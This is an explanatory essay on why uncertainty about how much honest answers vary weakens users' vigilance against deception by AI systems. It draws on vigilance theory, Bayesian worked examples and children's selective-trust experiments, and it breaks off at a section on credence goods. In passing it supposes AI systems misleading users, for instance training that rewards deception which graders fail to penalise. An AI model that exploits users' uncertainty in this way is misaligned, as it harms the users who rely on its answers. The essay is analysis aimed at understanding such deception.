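# How users' uncertainty about legitimate variation weakens their vigilance against AI deception

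## Why a surprising answer tells a user little when honest answers vary

Epistemic vigilance means evaluating a claim, and the person or system making it, before accepting the claim. People get most of what they know from others and can check little of it, so they watch for signs that something is wrong, such as surprise. When a colleague names a meeting time that clashes with the calendar, or a garage charges twice the usual price, most people check.

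A surprising answer is a useful warning only when honest, competent sources rarely give one, and on many questions they often do. Translators render the same sentence in different words, financial advisers disagree about pensions, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can give two different answers to the same question without either being wrong. A user who doesn't know how much honest answers vary has trouble telling whether an odd one reflects a mistake, an attempt to mislead or ordinary variation. This uncertainty should make users less vigilant against deception by AI systems. Psychologists and economists have studied several steps in this argument, but no known experiment has tested the whole argument on AI users.

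The same situation arises when a patient with a painful knee sees two competent doctors. Dr Bell recommends three months of exercises, which is what the patient expected. Dr Ames recommends an operation, which surprises her. Dr Ames may have misread the scan, in which case the advice is an error. Or Dr Ames may know that exercises would work as well, but recommend the operation because the clinic earns more from it. That would be deception, which means causing a false belief because the belief serves the sender's aims, or the aims that the sender's training rewarded. The definition mentions training to cover AI systems, which training may push towards misleading people whether or not they have anything that amounts to an intention. But perhaps both doctors read the scan correctly and know the same studies, and they weigh a faster recovery against the risks of surgery differently. Their disagreement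 is then legitimate variation, a difference among honest and competent sources that is not an error.

To tell these cases apart, the patient needs to compare Dr Ames's advice with an independent standard, meaning one that does not come from Dr Ames. Dr Bell's opinion is independent, but it is a poor standard if good doctors often disagree about knees.

### How people check what others tell them

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) sets out the theory behind the term. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce some effect in the listener, and a falsehood sometimes does that better than the truth. Since people still talk and listen to one another despite this conflict of interest, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average. They consider vigilance compatible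 with trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still pay some attention to everyone's path.

Some psychologists think people believe first and examine later. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. When a distraction interrupted the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. They cite a later study in which Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father". That study did not find automatic acceptance. On this view, vigilance takes effort, and people put little effort into checking claims that have no consequences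 for them.

Vigilance can concern the source or the content. A reliable informant (any person or system that tells someone something) must be competent and benevolent. Dr Ames, for example, must know about knees and want the patient to have that knowledge. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) use the term "motivational vigilance" for attention to the intentions and incentives behind a message. Selective trust means preferring some informants to others on evidence such as past accuracy, knowledge or motive, and psychologists have observed it in children as young as three. Sperber and colleagues report that even trained people find it hard to detect lies from non-verbal behaviour, so the patient will probably learn little about Dr Ames's honesty from the doctor's face.

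In vigilance towards content, listeners judge whether a remark is credible by checking whether it coheres with what they already believe. Understanding the remark already brings related beliefs to mind, so this check takes little extra effort. If the remark contradicts a belief that the listener holds with confidence, and the listener also trusts the speaker, the listener has to revise either the belief or the trust. Sperber and colleagues point out that it is not immediately clear which, and they expect people to make the smallest revision that restores coherence.

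Attributing the surprise to legitimate variation requires a smaller change in belief than either of these. The patient can keep believing that exercises suit a knee like hers, keep trusting Dr Ames, and conclude that doctors differ. She then has no contradiction left to look into. This is an inference from the theory. Her conclusion will often be correct, but she can reach it just as easily when Dr Ames is deceiving her.

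Direct evidence suggests that surprise alone can lower trust. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people, mostly recruited through Lund University, to rate a person's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading a claim the person had made. In one scenario, a clinical nurse specialist recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking Valium for a severe cough. On average, ratings fell by 1.12 points after unexpected claims and rose by 0.45 after expected ones. In a repeat with 79 online workers, ratings again rose after expected claims, but the fall after unexpected ones shrank to 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from no change. In another experiment, 416 people heard two claims from the same source. They found a neutral second claim 0.64 points less convincing when the first had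 been unexpected than when it had been expected.

Collins and colleagues stress that their participants found the unexpected claims unlikely but did not know them to be false. So people do treat surprise as evidence about a source, although the size of the effect is unsettled. None of these experiments varied how often an honest source would surprise the listener, and the rest of the argument depends on that frequency.

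### Sensitivity and criterion

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, borrows two terms from signal detection theory, the study of how observers distinguish signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells sound claims from unsound ones. The criterion is how much suspicion the judge needs before acting. A patient who wants another opinion at the slightest oddity has a low criterion, while one who waits for proof of fraud has a high one. Either may be good or bad at telling honest doctors from dishonest ones.

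The distinction matters because the two failings have different causes and remedies. Kubsch attributes sensitivity to what a person already knows, and says that a confident, fluent answer can shift the criterion towards trust. Fluency is therefore a rival explanation whenever users leave AI answers unchecked. Kubsch adds that thorough checking takes effort, so people do it only once their suspicion crosses a threshold, and otherwise accept the claim. A modest loss of suspicion can therefore make the difference between a thorough check and none.

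Some claims neither fit nor contradict what a person believes. In Kubsch's example, a student asks an AI system why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time and gets a wrong answer about the work done by gravity, phrased in correct physics vocabulary. Kubsch thinks a student who can't relate such a claim to what they already believe should treat that as a reason to look further, or at least to withhold belief. The knee patient, by contrast, can see that Dr Ames's advice conflicts with Dr Bell's. But she has no idea how much conflict to expect between honest doctors, so her problem is one of sensitivity, and urging her to be more suspicious would not solve it.

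Kubsch also judges calibration, the matching of trust to evidence, by the evidence a person has. By that measure, the patient may be well calibrated and still be deceived. The account is theoretical, and Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet tested vigilance as a measured disposition, including when an AI system is confidently wrong.

### An illustration in numbers

A small model shows how much sensitivity the patient loses. The figures are an illustration, picked for easy arithmetic, and they estimate nothing about real doctors or real AI systems. Suppose that 5% of sources are deceptive, and that a deceptive source surprises the user 80% of the time. Let *r* be the share of honest sources' answers that surprise the user. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of deception after one surprise:

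0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × *r*)

If honest sources surprise the user 10% of the time, the probability that a surprising answer came from a deceptive source is 0.04 ÷ 0.135, or about 30%. If they do so 60% of the time, it is 0.04 ÷ 0.61, or about 7%. Deceptive sources are equally common and behave the same way in both cases, so the drop is due entirely to honest sources surprising the user more often.

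The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the source is deceptive than if it is honest. For a surprising answer, it is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 in the narrow case and 0.8 ÷ 0.6, about 1.33, in the wide one. The user multiplies the starting odds of deception, 1 to 19, by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

When honest answers vary widely, an unsurprising answer also reassures the user less. It lowers the probability of deception from 5% to about 1.2% in the narrow case, but only to about 2.6% in the wide case.

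The user can compensate for this by raising the criterion, but will then miss more deceptive answers. Suppose the strength of surprise follows a bell curve for each kind of source, with equal spread. Sensitivity is then the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and it drops from about 2.1 in the narrow case to about 0.6 in the wide one. In the narrow case, a user can catch 80% of deceptive answers while wrongly suspecting 10% of honest ones. In the wide case, a user who still wants to suspect no more than 10% of honest answers must require much more surprise before suspecting deception, and will catch only about 24% of deceptive answers.

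### When the user does not know the range

So far we have assumed that the user knows how often honest sources give surprising answers. Real users often don't, and this uncertainty has an effect separate from how widely honest answers vary. Suppose two patients each receive several surprising recommendations in a row from one doctor. The first knows that honest doctors surprise her 35% of the time. The second thinks the figure is equally likely to be 10% or 60%, which also averages 35%. Both initially think there is a 5% chance that the doctor is deceiving them.

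| Surprises in a row | Honest rate known to be 35% | Honest rate 10% or 60%, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 22% | 15% |
| 3 | 39% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 25% |
| 5 | 77% | 31% |

The two patients are equally suspicious after one surprise. They diverge from the second onwards because each surprise, besides making the uncertain patient a little more suspicious of the doctor, also raises her estimate of how often honest doctors give surprising answers. After the first surprise, she puts the odds at six to one in favour of the 60% rate, assuming the doctor is honest. Later surprises are therefore weaker evidence of deception, and the likelihood ratio of each new one falls towards 1.33. If both patients would leave a doctor once deception seemed more likely than not, the one who knows the rate would leave after four surprises and the uncertain one after eight.

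The uncertain patient's caution is reasonable. If honest doctors surprise her 60% of the time, five surprising answers justify only an 18% suspicion that her doctor is deceiving her. A patient who wrongly assumed a rate of 35% would be much closer to accusing an honest doctor. But caution also protects deceptive sources for as long as she cannot tell how often honest ones would surprise her.

The result holds only if the unknown rate stays the same from one answer to the next, as it would if it reflected the state of medical opinion on knees. If the rate jumped at random between 10% and 60% with every consultation, the two patients would agree throughout.

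More evidence eventually helps in this example, since even 60% differs from 80%. But it can't reliably expose deception if honest sources might give surprising answers as often as deceptive ones. If the patient thinks the honest rate is equally likely to be 10% or 80%, the probability of deception never rises above about 9.5%, however many surprising answers she receives, because an honest doctor with an 80% rate would produce the same record.

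*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies a general version of this problem, in which people watch an endless series of signals about a hidden fact. If they know how often each signal occurs under each possible state of the world, they eventually learn the truth and agree about it. If they are unsure of those frequencies, the same long-run record may fit more than one state, which the paper calls an identification problem. In one example, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A few papers there make a candidate for promotion look excellent, but two thousand would make the president doubt the description of the journal. Repeated surprises can change the patient's idea of how honest doctors answer in the same way.

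Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that a vanishingly small amount of such uncertainty can leave two observers of the same record in lasting disagreement. Two patients could watch Dr Ames for years, see all the same advice, and end with different opinions of the doctor, without either having reasoned badly. The theorem concerns ideal reasoners and doesn't describe how real patients behave.

### Suspicion, checks and temptation

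Suspicion matters because of what people do with it. A simple formula gives the value of checking an answer:

value of checking = *p* × *L* × *q* − *c*

Here *p* is the probability of deception, *L* the loss it would cause, *q* the chance that a check exposes the deception, and *c* the cost of the check. The formula leaves out the benefit of catching ordinary errors and the harm of suspecting an honest doctor. It also assumes that exposing the deception prevents the whole loss.

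Suppose a needless operation would cost the patient the equivalent of £5,000, and another consultation costs £300 and would expose a deception 80% of the time. After one surprising answer in the narrow case, *p* is about 30%, and the consultation is worth roughly £885 more than it costs. In the wide case, *p* is about 7%, and the consultation is worth £38 less than it costs, so a patient deciding on these figures would skip it. Her weaker suspicion is the only reason the consultation is no longer worth its price.

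Wide variation can also make the check less informative. A third doctor who recommends exercises casts serious doubt on Dr Ames if honest doctors nearly always agree, but much less if they often disagree. Suppose *q* falls from 80% to 40% for this reason. The consultation would then lose £169 in the wide case. Even a patient with separate grounds for 30% suspicion would gain only £293 from it, about a third of what she gained before. This second loss depends on the kind of check. Honest doctors should agree on whether the scan really shows the damage that Dr Ames described, so asking another doctor about that keeps its value however much they differ about treatment.

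A user could also wait to see how things turn out. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, use simulations to compare reasoners who judge the quality of their evidence by outcomes with reasoners who judge it by how well it fits their expectations. They find that under some conditions no strategy helps. The patient may be close to such a case. If her knee recovers after the operation, she still will not know whether exercises would have worked as well. Economists call goods with this problem credence goods.

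A doctor who is considering deception also has less to fear when patients seldom check and their checks seldom work. Sperber and colleagues hold that most communication is honest at least partly because vigilance limits the situations in which dishonesty benefits the speaker. By the figures above, when the honest range is narrow and patients have the better check, investigating a surprising answer is worthwhile once about 1% of sources are deceptive. That threshold rises to about 12% with a wide range and the poorer check, so deception could become more than ten times as common before a calculating patient would respond.

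A rise in deception should eventually make people more suspicious, which would restore some of the deterrent. This may happen slowly, because people learn about the rise mainly from discovered cases, and variation in honest answers keeps cases from being discovered. Deception can also arise without anyone planning it. A company can drift towards whatever makes money without drawing complaints, and a training process can reinforce whatever its graders fail to penalise.

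This last effect has less support from experiments than from the arithmetic. Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, had pairs of people answer the same questions one after the other online. When competition gave senders an incentive to advise dishonestly, they responded to it, and receivers partly protected themselves by giving the advice less weight. The experiment does not address how senders behave when they know that receivers are unsure of the range of honest answers.

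### What published models of trust assume

Psychologists have built several mathematical models of how a rational listener should judge an informant. These models support the general approach here, which treats trust as an inference from evidence, but rest on different assumptions about what the listener knows.

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model a child who hears someone name an object. The child works out three things together from the label ℓ: the correct name *s*, whether the informant is knowledgeable (*k*), and whether the informant is trying to help (*h*). In symbols,

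P(*s*, *k*, *h* | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | *s*, *k*, *h*) × P(*s*) × P(*k*) × P(*h*)

In Shafto and colleagues' model, a knowledgeable informant always believes the correct name, and an ignorant one believes a name at random. A helpful informant tends to say what they believe, and an unhelpful one tends to avoid saying it. With one set of assumptions about how helpful and knowledgeable people usually are, the model's predictions correlated at 0.82 with four-year-olds' choices across four experiments. To fit three-year-olds' choices, Shafto and colleagues had to assume that these children start with a much stronger expectation that informants will be helpful.

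Each object in this model has exactly one correct name, and the child already knows the names of familiar objects, so the child can check an informant's answers independently. A knowledgeable, helpful informant almost never gives a different name, while an ignorant one guessing among four names would be wrong three times in four. In the small model's terms, *r* is close to zero for competent and honest sources, and the learner knows this. Representing the two doctors would require replacing the single correct name with a set of acceptable answers and leaving the learner unsure how large the set is. The learner could still jointly infer whether an informant is knowledgeable and helpful, but a mismatch would no longer be clear evidence of ignorance or ill will.

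Shafto and colleagues' listener also separates incompetence from bad intent, which the patient in the small model cannot do. The small model has only honest and deceptive sources, and includes every honest mistake in *r*. This simplification makes deception look somewhat easier to distinguish than it is.

Later work concentrates on motives. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, observe that earlier research had paid more attention to informants' competence. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) develops and tests this approach. In its model, a speaker chooses a recommendation using the weighted sum λ × (the listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's own reward), where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The listener knows this and reasons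 backwards from the recommendation to its likely merit. If a selfish speaker earns a large commission, the commission is enough to explain the recommendation, so the recommendation is only weak evidence that the product is good.

In the first of two experiments, 626 Americans judged recommendations about credit cards, houses or medical prescriptions from four kinds of informant with four levels of payment. They discounted advice more as the speaker's payment rose, and less when they thought the speaker benevolent. Average judgements correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99 across the sixteen conditions, but a much simpler rule, benevolence minus payment, fitted the raw judgements about equally well. The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the model from this rule by tying the speaker's reward to the listener's. In the medical scenario, for instance, drug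 companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Larger payments now raised trust, which only the model had predicted.

These results show a limit to the argument from surprise. A patient who learns that Dr Ames receives a fee for every operation has reason to be suspicious however much honest doctors differ. If that knowledge raised her starting probability of deception from 5% to 30%, a single surprising answer would raise it to about 36%, even if honest doctors surprised her 60% of the time. People who know a speaker's motive can therefore stay vigilant even when they are unsure how much honest answers vary. The participants in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* knew the motives because the researchers told them exactly what each speaker stood to gain, but users of an AI system are rarely told this. The paper's model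 also assumes that one option is better for the listener and that benevolent speakers will recommend it, apart from some random noise, so it does not cover two benevolent doctors who disagree for good reasons.

A speaker can deceive by choosing which true things to say. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) models speakers who do this, such as an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who reports that some patients improved and omits that most did not. In the simulations, trusting listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners recovered the truth more accurately but more slowly, because they asked what else the speaker could have said. The more things an honest speaker might reasonably have said, the harder that question is to answer, so legitimate variation should weaken this defence too,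 although Fang and colleagues did not set out to test that.

All of these models describe ideal or nearly ideal reasoners, and real ones may do worse. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle using clues from informants with different intentions. They found limits in how participants reasoned from random and deliberately misleading clues. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper mainly about vigilance in AI agents, cites research in which listeners failed to guard against speakers who anticipate how the listener will interpret them. If such lapses are common, the figures of 77% and 31% better describe what a careful user could justify than what users will feel.

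## Children judging speakers with a foreign accent

Listeners can easily explain a grammatical mistake by someone with a foreign accent, because people often make mistakes in a second language. The same mistake by a native speaker is harder to explain. Psychologists have used this difference to test whether children hold an error against a speaker less when the speaker has an obvious excuse. Their experiments bear on an early step in the argument about AI users, that an odd remark is a weaker warning sign when honest speakers might well make it.

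### How a selective-trust experiment works

In the standard experiment, a child watches two strangers name objects that the child already knows. One calls a spoon a spoon, and the other calls it a duck. The two then give different made-up names to an object the child has never seen, such as a metal bathroom hook. The experimenter asks the child what the object is called, so the child has to decide whom to believe. Children who ignored the earlier mistakes would choose the accurate speaker about half the time, so choosing that speaker more often suggests that they are using past accuracy as evidence.

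*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, also described in *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009), children aged 3 and 4 watched a film of an accurate and an inaccurate informant naming three familiar objects. The 4-year-olds then preferred to ask the accurate informant about new objects and to accept that informant's answers. The 3-year-olds showed no preference.

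Children might behave this way without thinking about who knows more. They may simply pay closer attention to a speaker who names things correctly, because she says what they expect to hear. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested this by reversing the order of events. Their 42 five-year-olds first heard two speakers apply the word "Mido" to different objects, and only later learned which speaker named familiar things correctly. Even so, 69% chose the accurate speaker's object, and more than half of those children gave the speakers' reliability as their reason. They can't have been listening more closely to the accurate speaker when they heard the new word, because they didn't yet know which speaker was accurate.

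Bad grammar is weaker evidence against a speaker than calling a spoon by the wrong name, because someone can get a verb wrong and still know what things are called.

### Noticing an error without holding it against the speaker

Earlier research found that older 4-year-olds would rather learn new words from a native speaker with correct grammar than from one who makes mistakes. Rett and White (2022), in *Children Treat Grammatical Errors Differently for Native and Non-Native Speakers*, asked whether the same mistakes matter less when the speaker has a foreign accent. In their first experiment, 80 children aged 5 and 6 who spoke only English played a tablet game at children's museums in southern Ontario. Half heard two women with local accents. The other half heard two women whose first languages were Cantonese and Mandarin. Adult listeners had rated these women's accents as moderate and equally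 strong.

The experimenter showed the child two unfamiliar toys and said that one was a "mido" and that only one of the two women knew which. Each woman then named three familiar objects. Both always used the right names, but one used a different wrong verb each time, as in "That am a ball", "That be a fork" and "That are a crayon". Next, the women each called a different toy the mido, with the ungrammatical one saying "This be a mido", and the child chose between the toys. Finally, the experimenter said that one of the women had said silly things and asked which one. Every child went through this twice, with new pictures and objects.

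A second experiment, with 40 other children, used the same two foreign-accented women, but the ungrammatical speaker now made errors in word order, such as "That is a tree tall", "That a friendly dog is" and "That a little is shoe".

| Accent of both speakers | Kind of error | Children | Trusted the grammatical speaker | Picked the ungrammatical speaker as "silly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Verb | 40 | 75% | 68% |
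| Foreign | Verb | 40 | 58% | 75% |
| Foreign | Word order | 40 | 77.5% | 72.5% |

When the speakers had local accents, children clearly trusted the one who made verb errors less. When the speakers had foreign accents, children chose the grammatical speaker 58% of the time, which Rett and White could not distinguish from guessing. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval around the 58% ran from 42% to 73%, so the children who heard foreign accents may still have had a weak preference for the grammatical speaker.

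The "silly" answers show that these children noticed the errors. They identified the ungrammatical speaker about as often as the other group did, but gave her mistakes less weight when deciding whom to believe. Similarly, an AI user who accepts an odd answer may have overlooked the oddity, or may have noticed it and assumed that such systems write that way. A researcher who records only whether the user objects can't tell which.

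Grammatical slips are errors, so they are not legitimate variation in the strict sense. They resemble it because an honest speaker who knows the right name can still make them. If children think that such speakers often do, then the likelihood-ratio model of the previous section predicts the lower weight that Rett and White observed. But the children may have had other reasons. Rett and White suggest three:

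- Children may have learned from experience that foreign accents and grammatical errors go together.
- They may treat both as signs that a person comes from far away, so that the errors add nothing to what the accent has already told them.
- Foreign-accented speech varies more in its sounds and rhythm, and children who hear this variation may expect the speaker to vary in other ways too.

The third suggestion best matches the case of a user who sees an AI system's phrasing change from day to day and therefore expects its content to change too. Rett and White didn't collect detailed information about the children's exposure to accents, so they could not test the suggestions against one another. They point out that people learning English seldom switch between "am", "be" and "are" in this way. If the children expected mistakes from foreign speakers, they apparently had only a rough idea of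 which ones. A user may likewise know that honest answers vary without knowing how, although the experiment did not measure how sure the children were about which mistakes were normal.

### Which errors still count

Word-order errors did lower trust in a foreign-accented speaker. Children who heard them chose the grammatical speaker 77.5% of the time, reliably more often than children who heard the same women make verb errors (58%). Rett and White take this to mean that children's tolerance has a threshold, but word-order errors may just be easier to notice.

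The "silly" answers count against that alternative, since children picked out the ungrammatical speaker equally often for both kinds of error. But this measure is crude, because children were asked only which of two speakers was silly, not how silly she seemed. A child could choose correctly after both "That am a ball" and "That a friendly dog is" while finding the second much stranger.

Word-order errors also make an English sentence harder to understand than verb errors do, and foreign speakers make them less often. Only the difference in frequency concerns the range of mistakes that a competent speaker makes. Adults seem to be sensitive to this difference. Rett and White cite a study in which Spanish listeners' brain responses to gender errors, which are common among learners, shrank when the speaker had an English accent, but their responses to the less typical number errors did not.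 It is still unclear whether children were responding to how severe the errors were or to how unusual they were.

The second experiment also had no speakers with local accents. Children might have trusted a local speaker even less after the same word-order errors, which would mean they still made some allowance for the foreign accent. The experiment shows that severe errors can outweigh such an allowance, but not that children had stopped making one.

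Children weigh naming errors heavily, whatever the speaker's accent. In *Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels*, Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) had 61 children aged 3 to 5 choose between a speaker with an American accent and one with a Spanish accent. Two bilingual women each recorded both accents, so differences in looks or voice would not affect the results. At first, every age group preferred the American-accented speaker for the names of new objects, choosing her 65% to 78% of the time. One speaker then named four familiar objects correctly while the other got all four wrong. When the American-accented speaker made the mistakes, 4-year-olds then chose her only 30% of the time and 5-year-olds only 25%. Three-year-olds chose her about half the time.

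In a second experiment, with 72 four-year-olds, half the children heard one speaker who was right about three of the four familiar objects and another who was right about only one. When the more accurate speaker had the foreign accent, the children still chose her 64% of the time, compared with 78% when she was right about all four objects and the other speaker was wrong about all four.

Without needing to know how foreigners usually talk, these children could tell that a speaker who called a brush a plate was wrong, because they knew what a brush was. This let them set aside their first impression of an accent after only four examples. People ask AI systems many questions whose answers they can't check against something they already know.

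### Whether the children were right to excuse the errors

One could object that we can't draw any lesson about weak vigilance from Rett and White's first experiment, because the children behaved sensibly. Both women had named every familiar object correctly, and a speaker's grammar is weak evidence of whether she knows the name of a toy, so guessing between them was arguably the best response.

Other research supports the view that children consider what an error indicates. Sobel and Corriveau (2010) note that preschoolers who have heard a speaker name objects accurately also trust that speaker about what a new object does. Sobel and Corriveau consider this reasonable because an object's name and function are closely connected.

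Children can also consider why someone made a mistake. In *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009), 67 children aged 3 to 6 played a game with a puppet. The experimenter hid one of two toys in a tunnel, and the players had to say which it was. They could tell by looking if the toys differed in colour, or by touching if they differed in hardness. The puppet first made three mistakes in a row. For some children it had an excuse, such as having only felt the hidden toy when the two toys differed in colour, and for the others it had none. The puppet was then allowed to look or feel as needed, and it twice contradicted the child, who could only guess. Among children who had seen the puppet make excusable mistakes, 71% believed it both times, compared with 34% of the others.

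Children are not always so forgiving. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a speaker misnamed familiar objects while wearing a blindfold. Children understood why she had made the mistakes but still held them against her after she took the blindfold off. An excuse alone may not be enough when the mistakes concern names, since names are what the child wants to learn.

Still, the irrelevance of grammar to vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because bad grammar did matter when children judged local speakers. Perhaps children think a native adult who says "That am a ball" is careless or playing a trick. Corriveau and colleagues found something similar when they asked children why a speaker had called a brush a plate and gave them two explanations to choose from. Most children of each age said that the foreign-accented speaker "didn't know" the word, whereas most said that the American-accented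 speaker was "just pretending".

In the second experiment, 65% of children attributed a foreign-accented speaker's errors to ignorance, as did 67% of those who had heard two American accents. Only 30% did so when an American-accented speaker made the errors alongside an accurate speaker with a foreign accent. Hearing the accurate foreigner seems to have made ignorance a less plausible excuse for the American. The results show that a listener's beliefs about a speaker's background can change whether the listener attributes an error to ignorance or to intention. They do not show that children suspected anyone of deceiving them, because the answers concern playful pretence.

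The objection is a good defence of the children, but it weakens the argument about AI users less, because that argument doesn't require users to be irrational. Excusing a speaker's errors can be reasonable and still protect a dishonest speaker, as the knee patient's caution can. Rett and White's experiment can't show how much harm this does, because the names were invented and neither toy was really a mido.

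### Checking a surprising claim

The drawback is easier to see when a speaker says something false that the child could check. In *The Quest for Truth*, St. Pierre, White and colleagues (2025) showed 144 children aged 5 to 7 in the Toronto area a row of five Russian dolls, the smallest weighing 16 grams and the largest 168. Each child first pointed to the largest as the heaviest. The experimenter, who had either a Canadian or a foreign accent, then said that the smallest was heavier than all the others. She asked again which was the heaviest, moved the dolls within reach, and left the room for a minute.

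| | Canadian accent | Foreign accent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the false claim at first | 87% | 86% |
| Picked up the smallest doll and another one | 72% | 48% |
| Still agreed when the experimenter returned | 38% | 59% |

The experimenter's accent did not affect what children said at first, but far fewer children picked up the dolls to check the claim when the experimenter had a foreign accent. When St. Pierre and colleagues controlled for which children had checked, accent no longer reliably affected the final answer. This suggests that more children kept repeating the falsehood to foreign-accented experimenters because fewer had tested it.

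People who distrust a speaker may not check that speaker's claims more. Children in Corriveau and colleagues' experiments initially trusted speakers with a foreign accent less, yet the children in St. Pierre and colleagues' study checked such a speaker's claims less. St. Pierre and colleagues offer several explanations. The children may have dismissed what a foreigner said and not bothered to test it. They may have been more open to the claim because they assumed that dolls from a distant place could work differently. Or they may have felt less comfortable touching things around someone with an unfamiliar accent.

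Only the second explanation involves a wider range of acceptable claims, and the experiment can't separate it from the others. Some evidence points to discomfort. Among children who had tested the dolls, 24% told the foreign-accented experimenter she was wrong, compared with 39% for the Canadian-accented one, although this difference was not statistically significant. St. Pierre and colleagues also asked about everyday contact with other accents for most of the children, but it did not predict their behaviour. Only two women represented each kind of accent, so other differences between the women could have affected the results.

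In this experiment, children's agreement with a speaker did not reliably show what they believed. Among children who had felt that the smallest doll was lighter, 43% still agreed with the foreign-accented experimenter and 29% with the Canadian-accented one. Corriveau and colleagues saw milder signs of this in their first experiment, where seven children repeated an American-accented speaker's wrong name for a familiar object, but all corrected themselves when the experimenter asked what it really was.

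The experimenter knew her claim was false, so the deception was intentional, but it was done for the study and did not harm the children. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (2025) describes a field study closer to harmful deception, in which strangers tried to get children aged 3 to 6 to leave with them. When the stranger's information was inaccurate, most 5- and 6-year-olds refused. Neither study varied how much honest adults might differ, so neither shows whether uncertainty about such differences helps a deceiver.

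### Advice that is right half the time

The experiments on accents involve only a few remarks from each speaker. With a longer record, children might learn how far to trust an informant. Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021), in *Testimony Bias Lingers Across Development Under Uncertainty*, gave 102 children aged 4 to 9 two hundred chances to find a coin under one of eight rocks. Before each choice, a hand on the screen pointed to a rock. The children believed the hand showed the suggestion of a woman they had just met, who was playing in another room. Her suggestions were right 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, depending on the group, and the game revealed the coin after every choice. One rock hid the coin 70% of the time, so children whose adviser was right half the time would have done better to ignore her and always choose that rock.

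| Suggestion right | Children followed the woman | Children followed the computer's cue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 92% | 86% |
| 50% of the time | 65% | 52% |
| 10% of the time | 21% | 19% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment with 89 children, in which a patch of pixels replaced the hand and the experimenter claimed not to know why it was there. Children gradually followed the good adviser more and the bad one less, but their use of the adviser who was right half the time did not change reliably. Half the children in that adviser's group were best described as simply doing what she suggested, compared with 21% of those who saw an equally unreliable patch of pixels. Younger children gave her suggestions more weight than older ones did.

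An informant with a mixed record can therefore keep considerable influence, even when every mistake is revealed immediately. However, the adviser's answers were clearly wrong when they were mistaken, and the children had no reason to think that several answers might be acceptable. There is also only tentative evidence that human advice has special influence mainly when its reliability is uncertain, because one of the relevant comparisons was not statistically significant.

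The comparison with pixels reveals little about AI, because an assistant that writes fluent sentences and gives reasons may seem to children more like the woman in the next room than like a glitch on a screen. Plate and colleagues did not test a conversational system, but they cite research in which kindergartners and second graders did not readily distinguish between teachers and the Internet as sources of knowledge.

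### Evidence from adults

Adults may judge informants by different evidence than children do. In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (2026), Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues had informants say, either confidently or as a guess, which of two blocks would make a machine play music. The results then favoured the other block. Adults gave more benefit of the doubt to informants who had admitted to guessing than to those who had been confidently wrong. Four-year-olds considered informants' past accuracy but not whether their confidence had been justified, and 3-year-olds showed only limited signs of tracking accuracy.

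Adults also excuse some errors and not others, and they can excuse an error because the speaker admitted uncertainty. This tendency could protect users from an AI system that is confidently wrong, provided they discover the error. It could also lead them to forgive a system that hedges everything it says. Gelpí and colleagues did not study AI systems, so both possibilities are inferences.

Noticing that a speaker is unreliable may also have little effect on what adults learn. In *The effect of speaker reliability on adult cross-situational word learning* (2022), Rivera-Vera, Andringa and colleagues taught adults new words from speakers who had named objects either consistently or inconsistently. In the first experiment, the 60 Dutch-speaking participants rated the inconsistent speaker as less reliable, but the researchers found no evidence that they learned fewer words from him. In the second,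 where participants learned from both kinds of speaker, even the ratings did not differ.

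## Taxi passengers who do not know the city

The speakers in the experiments with children followed a script regardless of who was listening. Outside the laboratory, a speaker can judge how much the listener knows and deceive only people who seem unlikely to notice. To test whether sellers do this, economists have sent undercover passengers to ride in taxis in Athens and, more recently, built experimental markets in which language models play the seller.

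### Needless detours and false bills

Buyers of credence goods, such as the patient's knee operation, may not know even afterwards whether they got what they needed. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) gives the example of a car owner at a garage. The mechanic may replace parts that still work (overtreatment), do too little to get the car running (undertreatment), or do the right repair but bill for more work than was done (overcharging).

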